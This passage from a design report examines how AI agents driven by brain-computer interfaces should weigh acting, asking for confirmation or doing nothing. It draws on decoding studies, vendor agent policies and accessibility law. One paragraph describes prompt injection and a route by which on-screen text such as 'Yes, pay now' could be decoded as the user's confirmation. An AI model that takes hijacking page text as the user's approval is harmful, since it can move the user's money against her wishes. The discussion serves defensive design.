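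The agent may then make matters worse by checking the request against her payment history. Fifty pounds looks normal, and if the agent counts this as new evidence of the same strength, its confidence rises to 99.6%. But the estimates for C and U are dependent here because both are based on what she usually does, so the agent has counted the same fact twice.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, studied how context affects confidence. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. From three seconds of signal, a decoder had to identify the matching piece of speech among 1,464 candidates. The system then added a score based on context to the score based on the brain signal:

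$$\text{combined score} = \text{brain score} + \alpha\times\text{context score}$$

Context raised accuracy from 44% to 59%. Zhang and Liu measured confidence as the gap between the two highest combined scores. Overall, this gap separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.87.

The results were different among cases that the brain signal alone had got wrong. Adding context corrected some of these and left others wrong. When the correct answer had ranked second or third before context was added, confidence tended to be higher for the corrected cases than for the remaining errors (AUROC 0.70). When it had ranked between 21st and 50th, confidence tended to be higher for the remaining errors (AUROC 0.39). Nearly half of all remaining errors came from cases in which the correct answer had initially ranked below 20th.

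This happens because when the correct answer starts far behind, most of the boost from context goes to catching up, so it can win only narrowly. Two wrong answers may start level, and context can then push one far ahead. In one case, context moved the correct answer from 40th place to seventh, while the gap between the top two answers, both wrong, grew from 0.07 to 3.54.

Keeping the two scores separate can fix this, but recalibration can't, because it doesn't change which cases have the higher confidence. For answers initially ranked 21st to 50th, the gap in the context scores alone separated corrected cases from remaining errors with an AUROC of 0.94. When Zhang and Liu trained an estimator on both sets of scores, the system could give a single answer in 58% of cases and be right in 90.5% of them. Using the combined gap, it answered in 49% of cases and was right in 89% of them.

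The experiment used recordings and a fixed list of answers, whereas an agent faces open-ended requests from someone who may not be giving a command at all. The same reversal can happen in any system that adds a context score to a brain score, though how often it matters for implants is unknown. The decoder should therefore tell the agent which candidates the brain signal supported before the language model changed the ranking. In the example above, the agent would then see that "fifteen" had been the leading candidate.

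Some EEG systems produce text from very little brain evidence. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) replaced the EEG in a widely used benchmark with random noise in both training and testing. Across several kinds of model, the scores were statistically indistinguishable from those with real EEG. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) fed noise to an existing decoder during testing, and the decoder still produced grammatical sentences with little content, many beginning "He was".

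EEG may still contain some usable language signal. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) decodes a few key words from EEG, then has a language model build a sentence around them. Its control tests indicate that the improvement came from the decoded words and not just from the language model. *EEGHyena2* (2026) suggests using language models to judge between candidates instead of generating text, so that people can inspect each decision. Speech implants pick up far more signal, as their accuracy in copying tests shows.

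The noise test would be useful for any system connected to an agent. Developers could feed the system noise or recordings of idle time and count the usable requests it produces. In the earlier example, 5% of false openings led to a usable request. If a stronger language model raised that share to 50%, the probability that a usable request was real would fall from 97% to 74%, even though the sentences would look better.

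### When the agent infers the goal

An agent can also use context to work out what the user is trying to do and help finish it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this at the University of California, Los Angeles, with three healthy people and a man with no movement in his legs. Their study, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

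The participants wore EEG caps and controlled a cursor by making or attempting movements. The paralysed man tried to move his left leg, right leg or both legs to send the cursor left, right or up, and kept still to send it down. A neural network extracted features from the EEG. A Kalman filter, which continually updates an estimate from noisy measurements, then converted those features into cursor velocity.

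In the cursor task, eight targets surrounded a central one, and the participant had to hold the cursor on the correct target for half a second. An AI "copilot" used the cursor's position and decoded velocity to estimate how likely each of the nine targets was to be the goal. Each target then pulled on the cursor in proportion to its probability. The researchers trained the copilot in a simulation with artificial cursor movements, rewarding it when the cursor moved towards the right target.

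With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 4.3 times as many targets per minute, according to the 2024 preprint. The abstract of the published version, as quoted in Special Education Today, gives 3.9 times. The healthy participants slightly more than doubled their rate. Most of the gain came at the end of each movement. The median time between first touching a target and settling on it fell from 4.74 to 0.05 seconds, while the time to reach the target did not fall significantly.

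Users spent those 4.74 seconds mostly struggling to keep an unsteady cursor in place. Few would miss the delay, but it also gave them time to steer away from a wrong target. If the copilot guesses wrong, it pulls the cursor to the wrong target just as quickly, and the user then has only the half-second hold to steer away. Lee and colleagues point out that the copilot identified the goal correctly in every successful trial, but this is true by definition because a trial counted as successful only if the cursor reached the right target. Each trial also had an assigned target, so the test did not show what the copilot does when the user wants none of the targets.

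In the robot arm task, a camera and an object-recognition model located four blocks and four crosses on a table. The participant steered the arm, which automatically picked up a block when it came within 2.54 centimetres of one and put the block down when it came near a cross. Without the copilot, the participant had to hold the arm over a block or cross to command it to pick up or put down the block.

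The supplement to the published version of *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) reports that, in a task with one block at a time, the paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The three healthy participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 trials without it and 63 of 80 with it. Picking up the wrong block, placing it on the wrong cross or running out of time counted as failure.

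In a longer task, the participants had to move all four blocks in a set order and could correct their mistakes. The paralysed man ended with 93% of blocks in the right place, taking a median of 392 seconds per sequence. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he could not complete the task without the AI. The tasks differed in other ways, including a 40-second limit on movement in the shorter one, but the gap between 31% of trials and 93% of blocks suggests that the final result can depend heavily on being able to undo an action.

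In four of his seven long trials, the arm also used the direction of movement to choose between blocks and crosses. Once, it picked up a wrong block instead of the correct one, and on two other occasions it failed to put a block down after reaching a cross. These errors are small, but they show how an extra rule for guessing the user's goal can override a position the user has worked to reach.

The study is evidence that goal inference can make a weak interface usable for someone who could not otherwise complete a task. It is less clear how many people would benefit. The researchers tested two other people with paraplegia but stopped after one session because these participants' EEG did not change enough when they attempted leg movements.

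### The agent's guess and the user's choice

In *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want agents to go further and become active partners. In their example, a person with severe paralysis forms a general goal for controlling things at home. The agent interprets the goal and asks clarifying questions, which the person answers with a neural "yes" or "no". This could save the person a great deal of effort, because they would answer a few questions instead of spelling out every command.

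Chen and colleagues present no experiment in their position paper, but they take the main objection seriously. Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, so the user has to watch the agent constantly and may need several rounds of questions to correct an error, which is hard work through an interface that transmits little information. Chen and colleagues reply that models are improving, that an agent can report its confidence and ask when a request is ambiguous, and that it can learn from corrections. Asking depends on calibration, because an agent that is confidently wrong will not recognize that a request is ambiguous.

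They also propose measuring how often users override or challenge the agent:

$$\text{explicit disagreement rate} = \frac{\text{explicit disagreements}}{\text{interactions}}\times 100\%$$

They interpret a higher rate of objections as a sign that users are checking the agent's work, but it could equally mean that the agent makes many mistakes. A low rate might come from an excellent agent or from a user who is too tired to object. The rate would be much more informative alongside a count of the agent's actual errors.

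The evidence on what users want is mixed. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes work by Douglas and colleagues in which greater system autonomy reduced users' workload without reducing accuracy. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites an earlier finding that highly autonomous systems could outperform direct brain control, but that users preferred more control. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that shared control may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

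Suppose the woman has paid her electricity bill in 19 of the last 20 months. This month she thinks the amount is wrong and wants the agent to dispute it, but the decoder outputs only "electricity bill". An agent that fills in the missing verb from her history will choose "pay". Over the years that guess may be right 95% of the time, but it will be wrong whenever she wants to do something else.

More data about her habits would make the agent more confident in "pay", but it would not show what she decided this month. It also wouldn't help with a false activation, because the bill is still due, and paying it is just as plausible, when she has asked for nothing. The agent can reasonably use her history to find the invoice, fill in the amount and put "pay" at the top of a list, but the evidence that she wants to pay now has to come from her.

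## Deciding which actions need the user's confirmation

An agent that is 97% sure the user wants to make a payment can make it, ask the user first, or do nothing. The best choice depends on how much an unwanted payment would harm the user, how much a missed one would, and how hard it is for the user to answer a question.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Let p be the probability that she wants the action, and W the cost to her of an action she does not want. Acting at once then has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Doing nothing costs pM, where M is the cost of blocking an action she did want. Asking always costs a, the time and effort of answering, and the answer can go wrong too. The confirmation passes a share f of unwanted actions (its false-accept rate) and blocks a share r of wanted ones (its false-reject rate). The expected costs are

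$$\text{act: } (1-p)W \qquad \text{ask: } a+(1-p)fW+prM \qquad \text{do nothing: } pM$$

and the agent should choose the lowest.

For the electricity bill, suppose that p is 97%. The costs can be in any unit, because only their ratios matter. An unwanted payment costs 1,000 points, a blocked one costs 60 (a late fee and the effort of repeating the command), and answering a question costs 8. The confirmation errs 5% of the time in each direction. Acting then costs 30 points, asking 12.4 and doing nothing 58.2, so the agent should ask. If an unwanted action cost only 20 points and nothing else changed, acting would cost 0.6 points and asking 10.9, so the agent should act. Asking is cheaper than acting when

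$$W > \frac{a+prM}{(1-p)(1-f)} = \frac{10.91}{0.0285} \approx 383$$

The rule is adapted from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper from Microsoft Research. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read the user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing, depending on the estimate. Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted, then calculated the two probabilities at which the best choice changes. The version here separates out f and r because a BCI user's "yes" must also be decoded.

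With the other figures as in the example, the ranges are:

| Cost of an unwanted action | Do nothing if p is | Ask if p is | Act if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | Below 16% | 16% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 1,000 points | Below 54% | 54% to 98.8% | Above 98.8% |
| 10,000 points | Below 91% | 91% to 99.9% | Above 99.9% |

Higher stakes raise both limits. The upper limit rises because acting without asking becomes riskier, and the lower one rises because the confirmation still lets through one unwanted action in 20. At a p of 97%, asking is worse than doing nothing once W exceeds about 31,500 points. For actions with a W that high, the designers need a confirmation with a lower false-accept rate.

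A weak confirmation can't make up for a bad detector either. The all-day detector described earlier produced 46 false activations for every 45 real commands, so p is about 49%. For a 1,000-point payment, asking would lose an average of 34.8 points each time, compared with 29.7 for doing nothing. The agent should therefore ignore payment commands from that detector unless it has other evidence that they are real or a stricter way to confirm them.

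The upper limit of 98.8% assumes that the agent can tell 97% from 99%, and the evidence on calibration gives no reason to think it can. If the agent reports 99% confidence when the true figure is 90%, it will act with an expected loss of 100 points, compared with 15.7 if it had asked. If it asks when the true figure is 99.5%, it loses about six points more than it would by acting. Because the first mistake leads to a much larger loss, a sensible designer would have the agent ask before every action with a large potential loss, however confident it is.

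Horvitz recommends that an unsure program do less, but do it correctly. For example, when LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Similarly, instead of doing nothing, an agent can fill in the payment form and leave it as a draft. If the draft reduces the penalty for a blocked payment from 60 points to 10, leaving it carries a penalty of 9.7 points, compared with 10.0 for interrupting her. She can then approve the payment when she next looks at the screen.

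### Estimating the cost of an unwanted action

The agent can't look up W, but it can estimate it roughly. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an earlier agent that worked in a web browser, describes how the company graded tasks by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. In its example of buying shoes, the agent searches, goes to the checkout and completes the purchase. Only the last step needs a safeguard, because buying the wrong pair would inconvenience the user.

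Designers can start with a list that classifies tools by how much harm a mistake could do. Mistakes in reading an invoice or drafting a reply do almost no harm, while mistakes in sending, paying or deleting can do a lot. The agent should treat its actions with any unlisted tool as irreversible until someone classifies that tool. The list gives a starting estimate of the harm, which the agent has to adjust to each case.

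The next thing to establish is whether an undo exists and how long it lasts. If L is the loss when nobody undoes the action, c is the cost of undoing it, and u is the probability that the user notices and undoes it in time, then

$$W = uc + (1-u)L$$

Suppose L is 1,000 points and c is 100. If the woman would catch 80% of unwanted purchases in time, W is 280 and the agent should go ahead. W rises to 550 if she would catch only half, and the agent should then ask her to confirm. An undo button she can't operate, or a notice she never sees, does not reduce W.

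The law sometimes lets users reverse a purchase. According to ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026), EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without penalty, and 30 days for a private pension. Since 19 June 2026, the website or app that took the order must also provide a way to withdraw. De Smedt writes in *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* that the rule covers the vast majority of online sales to consumers in the EU. An agent could therefore give a lower W to a purchase from an EU shop than to a bank transfer of the same size. It should still count the effort of returning the goods, which may be considerable for someone who cannot lift a parcel.

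Whether a payment is large depends on what the user can afford. An agent that asks for confirmation only above £50 could make twenty payments of £49 without asking, so there also has to be a limit on total spending per day or month.

Some mistakes can harm people other than the user. A message sent to the wrong person may reveal something about a third person, and a robot arm can hit a carer. A user may decide to risk their own money to avoid being asked for confirmation, but they cannot accept the risk of injury on their carer's behalf.

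The hardest cases are chains of steps that each look harmless. Moving old photographs to the bin is reversible, and emptying the bin looks like tidying up, but together the two steps destroy the photographs. An email that reads "Yes, go ahead" may commit the user to a £5,000 building job. The agent therefore has to estimate W for the whole plan and ask before the last step it can still undo. By then it has the payee, the amount and the date, so it can show the user exactly what she would be approving.

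The page can change between the user's approval and the agent's click. OpenAI's sample code for developers guards against this by checking a button's position again immediately before pressing it, and stopping if the button has moved. The agent needs to check a payment total in the same way, because the user's approval of £84 no longer applies if the total has risen to £184.

### What current agents ask about

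Companies that build computer-using agents mostly use fixed lists of actions that need confirmation. In its current guide, OpenAI tells developers to have the user confirm purchases, anything that sends data, and changes that are destructive or hard to undo. Entering sensitive details in a form counts as sending them, because a web page can read its fields before the form is submitted. OpenAI also recommends limits on steps, time or cost, and a way to cancel.

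Developers have to build these checks themselves. In its integration recipes, OpenAI tells them to give the agent a way to pause for confirmation and to pass on any clarifying question it asks. Whoever connects a BCI to such an agent would therefore decide whether the user sees the question.

Anthropic sets stricter limits for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases, financial transactions and permanent deletions among the actions that Claude may not take, even with the user's permission. Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information. For everything else, the user chooses one of three modes. In manual mode, Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use, and works within it once the user approves. In automatic mode, a safety check reviews each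 action, blocks those classed as unsafe and sometimes pauses the task to prompt the user. The third mode skips both approvals and the automatic check. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, one version of the agent defaults to automatic mode, and Claude asks before it opens a financial site.

Under the cost rule, banning purchases means always choosing to do nothing. That makes sense for someone who can let the agent fill the basket and then press "Buy" with a mouse. A blocked purchase might cost that person two points and a question one point. With the other figures unchanged, doing nothing would then cost 1.9 points and asking 2.6. For the woman with the implant, a blocked payment costs 60 points because she can't easily finish the job herself. A ban would protect other users with little inconvenience, but it would take away one of her main reasons for using an agent.

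Automatic checks leave a different gap, because a misdecoded command can pass them. Anthropic's check looks for threats such as attempts to smuggle out data and prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in a web page to hijack the agent. A misdecoded command contains neither. If the woman says "Tell Anna I'm now coming" and the decoder outputs "Tell Anna I'm not coming", the message would pass any such test, even though it means the opposite of what she said. Anthropic advises users to stay close, or to switch to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

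A BCI also weakens one of the standard defences against prompt injection. Under OpenAI's guide, text on a web page can never grant permission, so an agent should ignore a page that reads "The user has approved this payment." But Kunz and colleagues found that silently reading a word and trying to say it produce similar activity in motor cortex. If the woman reads "Yes, pay now" on a page while the system is waiting for her answer, the decoder might output those words as hers, and the agent would take them as her confirmation.

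### Whether agents recognise an unclear request

A fixed list covers actions that are dangerous in themselves. It doesn't help when the action is ordinary but the request is ambiguous, as when the woman asks to pay "the electricity bill" and there are two. The agent then has to notice the ambiguity and ask which one she means. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for this. In the simplest, the agent declines when its uncertainty passes a threshold. In more advanced ones, it first identifies where the uncertainty comes from, or learns which question would reduce it most. The survey describes fixed thresholds as easy to use but brittle.

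In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested how well five language models judge when to ask for clarification. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish a hard task, where the agent should proceed carefully, from an incomplete request, where it should ask. Matsnev therefore had the models report both their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request at each step. The uncertainty score ranged from 0 (the request had exactly one correct interpretation) to 1 (critical details were missing), and the agent had to ask if it was 0.5 or higher.

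The tests used a simulated online shop and a simulated household, with 100 tasks in each. Matsnev made half the tasks ambiguous by deleting details, such as the colour of a product or where to put a mug. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concerned an ambiguous task. Recall is the share of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked a question.

| Model | Shop: precision | Shop: recall | Household: precision | Household: recall |
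|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 11% | 94% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 55% | 70% | 59% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 83% | 74% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 51% | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 26% | 71% | 73% |
| Asking every time | About 50% | 100% | About 50% | 100% |

GPT-5.1 asked the user a question in about half of the household tasks with incomplete requests, but in only about one in nine such shopping tasks. When it did ask during a shopping task, the request was usually complete. The shopping result is more worrying because agents are most likely to spend a user's money when shopping.

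Matsnev summarises precision and recall in a single score, F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Reporting two numbers instead of one raised the average F1 by about 0.28 in both settings. But an agent that always asked for confirmation would score about 0.67, and four of the five models scored lower than that in the shop. Because F1 doesn't account for the burden of answering questions, this comparison is unfair to the models for everyday use. It is reasonable for expensive purchases, where always asking would not have missed any action that needed confirmation.

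A different threshold would not have fixed the problem either. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 score from 0.72 to 0.88 in the household but reduced it from 0.61 to 0.19 in the shop.

Matsnev also found that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate in every test, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. Asking the models to assess their own uncertainty may have made them slightly worse at the tasks. Across all models and five sets of tasks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest instructions to 27.0% with the two-number method. With about 2,500 runs per method, this difference could be due to chance.

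The best agents of late 2026 are newer than the five models and may judge better. But even an ideal agent would rate its uncertainty at zero for "Pay the electricity bill" when the inbox holds one bill, because the request is complete and has only one interpretation. It would give the same rating if the sentence came from a false activation. A clarifying question deals with misread requests, but to catch wrong commands and false activations, the agent has to ask whether the user wants the action at all.

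### Rules for ordinary websites

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, includes a criterion on mistakes that users cannot take back in its accessibility guidelines. *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* (2008) covers pages that create legal commitments, carry out financial transactions, change or delete the user's stored data, or submit test answers. These pages must do at least one of three things: let the user reverse the submission, check the data for errors and let the user correct them, or let the user review, correct and confirm everything before it becomes final.

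A stricter criterion extends this to every page that requires the user to submit information. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)* explains that people with disabilities may be more likely to make mistakes or not notice them.

A website can meet the first criterion just by checking input for errors, but this does little for a BCI user. A check can catch an account number with a missing digit, but it can't catch "fifty pounds" decoded when the user said "fifteen", because fifty pounds is a valid amount. Only reversal and confirmation offer much protection for decoded commands.

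The larger problem is that the criterion applies to web pages, and an agent comes between the page and the user. Her bank may show a clear review screen with the payee and amount, but if the agent reads it and presses "Confirm", the bank has met the criterion even though she has reviewed nothing. The agent's developer has to make sure the agent shows her that screen first.

US contract law has a similar gap, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people avoid the effects of only some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's automated system. West Virginia's version of the rule, *Effect of change or error*, applies only if the system gave the person no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The person must also promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and not have benefited from it.

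A confirmation screen would normally count as an opportunity to correct the error. If the woman's agent clicked through one, the shop could argue that she had that opportunity. It could also argue that she made no error, because she said "fifteen" and her own decoder changed it to "fifty". Courts would then probably have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is less predictable. The rule was drafted for people who mistype an order, and it is unclear how it applies to a decoder.

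The European Union's directive on electronic commerce instead places a duty on the seller, who must provide "appropriate, effective and accessible technical means" of finding and correcting input errors before a consumer places an order. Orders made entirely by exchanging emails are exempt, so this protection would not cover a user whose agent buys things by email. As with the review screen, a seller can also offer the means of correction to an agent that never passes it on to the user.

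### The burden of being asked

Someone with a mouse can make a payment by pressing "Pay" once. Requiring someone using a brain-computer interface to request the payment and then approve it doubles their work, when each action already takes them more effort. It can also feel insulting, as if they were less able than other people to know what they want. And if the agent asks about everything, they may start saying yes without looking, in which case the confirmations add work but no protection.

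The charge of condescension is fair for some designs. There is no good reason to ask a user more questions because she is disabled. The reason to ask her is that the decoder makes mistakes that a mouse does not. Pressing "Pay" is also a separate, deliberate movement, and a confirmation adds an equivalent step that a decoded sentence may lack. The questions should therefore become rarer as the decoder improves, and a user without a disability should get the same questions when using an equally unreliable device.

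The cost rule counts the effort of answering, and it can also show when a confirmation is worthless because the user approves without looking. In the bill example, the right answer to 97 of every 100 questions is "yes", so approving without looking can easily become a habit. If she approves everything, asking costs at least 38 points, while acting at once costs only 30. Asking is worthwhile only if she lets through less than about 64% of unwanted payments. Harrell accepted about a quarter of his sentences as "mostly correct" instead of repairing them, which was reasonable in conversation but hints at how people respond when checking is laborious.

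The best defence is to ask less often. For a user who gives 50 commands a day, confirming every one takes 400 points, while confirming only two payments and a message takes 24, and each question is more likely to get her attention.

The user should also help set the limits. LookOut's users could enter their own values for each outcome or set the probabilities at which the program asked and acted. Most people would find it easier to give an instruction such as "Don't ask me about anything under £20." This leaves the value judgements to the user and the estimate of p to the system. Designers might still keep a minimum level of confirmation for actions that endanger other people. Changing the limits should also need confirmation, because otherwise one false activation could switch off all the other confirmations. In every mode, Anthropic's agent already requires explicit permission to change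 its permission settings.

Combining questions also saves effort. Confirming five bills separately would total 62 points, including the remaining risk of errors. If she can approve all five on one screen for 12 points of effort, the total falls to 34. Checking is also more worthwhile, because the chance that at least one of the five is unwanted is 14%, compared with 3% for a single bill. Errors are easier to overlook in a long list, but batching still has the lower total until she misses about 24% of the unwanted payments. She needs to be able to strike out one bill without rejecting the rest, and urgent requests can't wait for the batch.

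For routine actions, she can give permission in advance. Anthropic's agent lets users "always allow" actions on a particular website, with a few exceptions, and warns that it may then do things they didn't intend. This permission is too broad for a bank's website, where it might cover both checking a balance and emptying the account. A better permission would let the agent pay the electricity company once a month, up to £100, until the end of the year. Since the company would probably credit any overpayment to her account, W might be only 100 points, well below the 383 at which asking becomes worthwhile.

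With such a permission, the monthly payment no longer needs a decoded command. She gives the permission once, when she is rested and can check it carefully, and a misread signal can't then send the money to someone else or make the payment exceed the limit. The drawback is that if she wants to dispute a bill, the agent will still pay it unless she stops it. The agent therefore has to tell her in advance that a payment is due, and if the decoder misses her "stop", she pays a bill she meant to dispute.

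## Ways for the user to confirm

Suppose the agent has filled in the woman's electricity payment and stopped to ask her to confirm it. She has to answer with whatever she still controls, which may be her eyes, a muscle in her face or the brain signals that produced the request. The calculations above assumed that the confirmation would be wrong 5% of the time, whether she meant yes or no. Some real methods are more accurate, while others on a bad day are no better than guessing, and a method that suits a user now may fail as her disease progresses.

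### Holding the gaze on a button

An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where someone is looking, so a user can choose an on-screen button by looking at it. But people also look at things just to see them, so a user can set off commands without meaning to. Jacob (1990) called this the Midas touch problem, after the king whose touch turned everything to gold.

The usual remedy is a dwell time, the minimum time the gaze must stay on an item before the system selects it. Eyes normally rest on one spot for 200 to 600 milliseconds, so a dwell time in that range will select some items the user is only looking at. Longer dwell times are safer but feel unnatural. Jacob (1991), in *The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques*, used 150 to 250 milliseconds where a wrong choice did no harm because the user could override it by looking at something else. Where a choice was harder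 to undo, the user also had to press a button. Jacob never found a dwell time over three quarters of a second useful by itself, partly because people began to suspect that the computer had crashed.

In *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (Dastgheib and Pourmahdian, 2026), 69 people without motor impairments selected targets using a mouse, with software adding the lag and jitter of eye tracking. With a dwell time of 500 milliseconds, the error rate was 19.1%, compared with 1.8% for ordinary mouse clicks, and nearly all the simulated gaze errors were unintended selections. The experiment shows the effects of lag and jitter, but it may miss the errors people make when they read a screen while their eyes control the pointer.

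With practice, people can select by gaze using much shorter dwell times. Majaranta (2009) let beginners adjust their own dwell time while they learned to type by gaze. Over ten sessions, the average dwell time fell from 876 to 282 milliseconds, and the error rate fell from 1.28% to 0.36%. But people who type this way can delete stray letters as they go, so they may make many accidental selections even when the error rate is low. A user who accidentally confirms a payment may not be able to undo it.

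Designers can also reserve dwelling, or holding the gaze on an item, for selections and use a different eye movement for browsing. *GazeBlend* (2025) tested this with 24 people who found and played a piece of music on a phone that tracked their gaze with its front camera. When seated participants moved between pages with gaze gestures and selected by dwelling, about 10% of their actions were wrong, which is still far too many for payments. The error rate was lower than with several other combinations, though not clearly lower than with dwelling for both.

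Feedback gives the user a chance to look away before a selection takes effect. In the music player described in *Mind the Gaze* (2025), for example, the button first turns yellow. The designers set a one-second dwell time for song titles so that people could read them before selecting one. Payment details take longer to read than a song title, so the payee and amount should appear where looking has no effect, well away from the "Pay" button.

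Casey Harrell estimated that he chose the wrong rating by gaze less than 1% of the time, which suggests that a practised user with large buttons can select accurately this way. But some people find using gaze tiring, and ALS can eventually take away the ability to hold the eyes still. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* describes a patient who used a BCI for seven years, at first alongside eye tracking and finally as the only means of communication.

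### Switch scanning

A user who can produce only one reliable signal can still choose among many options through switch scanning. The computer highlights the options one after another, and the user activates a switch when it reaches the right one. The switch can be a button, a blink or a brain signal. *Alternative communication systems for people with severe motor disabilities* reports a writing speed of one or two words a minute with this method and notes that many people can use no other.

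The slowness matters much less for a confirmation, which may have only two options. If the computer highlights "Pay" and "Don't pay" for 1.5 seconds each, a cycle takes three seconds, and a user who misses her choice waits for it to be highlighted again.

Scanning also works without sight. *Writing Blindly in Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome with A Custom-Made Switch-Operated Voice-Scanning Communicator* describes Lisa, who wrote by listening to a synthetic voice and operating a switch. In about three minutes she typed, in Italian, "If it works for me, it works for everyone," without a mistake. She then asked whether the voice scanning could go faster. The researchers cut the pause between options from 1,200 to 800 milliseconds, and she still made no typing errors.

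*A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface* (Candrea, Shah and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurements for a brain-operated switch. The participant, a man with ALS who had electrodes on the surface of his brain, clicked by attempting a brief grasp. A classifier labelled his brain activity as "grasp" or "rest" ten times a second. The system clicked once enough recent labels were "grasp", a requirement equivalent to a dwell time.

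| "Grasp" labels required | Median delay before the click appeared | Attempts detected | False clicks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of the last 10 | 1.23 seconds | 93% | None, in one session |
| 7 of the last 7 | 0.93 seconds | 94.9% | 1.74 |
| 4 of the last 7 | 0.68 seconds | 97.8% | 6.03 |

Between the two lower rows, only the difference in delay is clearly larger than chance would explain. The man preferred the loosest setting because it missed fewer of his clicks, but a system could switch to the strictest one while "Pay" is on the screen.

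At six false clicks an hour, the chance of one falling within a single 1.5-second highlight is about 0.25%. If the prompt keeps cycling for a minute, "Pay" is highlighted for a total of 30 seconds, and the chance rises to about 5%. The prompt should therefore close after a cycle or two. These figures may be too low, because Candrea and colleagues counted false clicks while the man was spelling, and a user who is reading or talking may produce more.

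A less obvious danger is that a delayed click can approve an action the user meant to refuse. With the strictest setting and each option highlighted for 1.5 seconds, the user has only about a quarter of a second to begin her attempt. If she starts late, the click selects the next option, which could be "Pay" when she meant "Don't pay". Adding an empty step between the two solves this but makes the cycle slightly longer.

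Scanning doesn't suit someone who can't time a signal or keep track of the sequence. The man in this study could still partly close his fingers, so his results may not apply to people with no movement.

### Selecting twice and reading back

Many computer programs show an "Are you sure?" prompt after the user presses a button. When the user selects by gaze or with a brain-controlled cursor, an absent-minded stare or a stuck cursor can select both buttons if the second appears exactly where the first was. Placing the second button on the other side of the screen prevents this, because the user has to move to it. If each button has a dwell time of half a second, the whole confirmation takes little more than a second.

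Some brain-controlled spellers already require two selections. In *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, a man with no usable movement had to select a group of letters, select it again to confirm, and then do the same for the letter. The man in Candrea's study needed two clicks for every key, one for the row and one for the column. He still produced one or two wrong characters for every hundred correct ones, perhaps because he mistimed some of his clicks.

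A second selection shows that the user meant to select the button, but not that the decoder got her sentence right, so the system also needs to present the sentence to her before anyone acts on it. Harrell's system displays each word as it is decoded, and a synthetic voice can speak the sentence once he has finished. Reading ten words takes perhaps three seconds, and hearing them takes about four.

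It is uncertain how many errors reading back catches, because Card and colleagues could not count the mistakes that Harrell overlooked at home. Errors in numbers are probably the easiest to miss, since "fifty pounds" reads just as smoothly as "fifteen pounds". Reading back also depends on the user being alert enough to check.

### Using a different part of the body

For commands that are hard to undo, Jacob's solution was to have users choose with their eyes and confirm by hand. People who can't use their hands can sometimes confirm with another muscle.

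Users of NOIR, a brain-controlled robot system developed at Stanford University, confirm their choices by tensing the jaw. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *NOIR*, tested it with three healthy people, who wore an electrode cap and directed the robot in household tasks such as wiping up a spill and making a sandwich. To choose an object, the user looks at it for ten seconds while it flickers on a screen. To choose what the robot should do with it, the user imagines moving a hand or the legs, or rests. At each stage, the user can tense the jaw to confirm or reject the result, and the system detects the tension within half a second.

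Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NOIR 2.0*, improved the decoding and tested it on one healthy person.

| Accuracy during tasks | NOIR | NOIR 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the object | 81% | 88% |
| Choosing the action | 42% | 61% |
| Confirming or interrupting with the jaw | 100% | 100% |

If errors in the two choices are independent, the original system got both the object and the action right about 34% of the time, and the newer one about 54%. Without the jaw signal, the robot would have started with the wrong object or action in roughly half to two thirds of cases. At the scalp, electrical signals from muscles are much stronger than those from the brain, so a simple threshold was enough to detect a jaw clench.

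The robot was unreliable even though confirmation was reliable. Kim reports in *Safe & Intelligent Brain-Robot Interfaces* that the original NOIR took an average of 1.8 attempts before a task succeeded. When the user reached a state she couldn't recover from, the researchers reset the scene and she started again. A household can't undo a mistake such as spilling a pot of tea that way.

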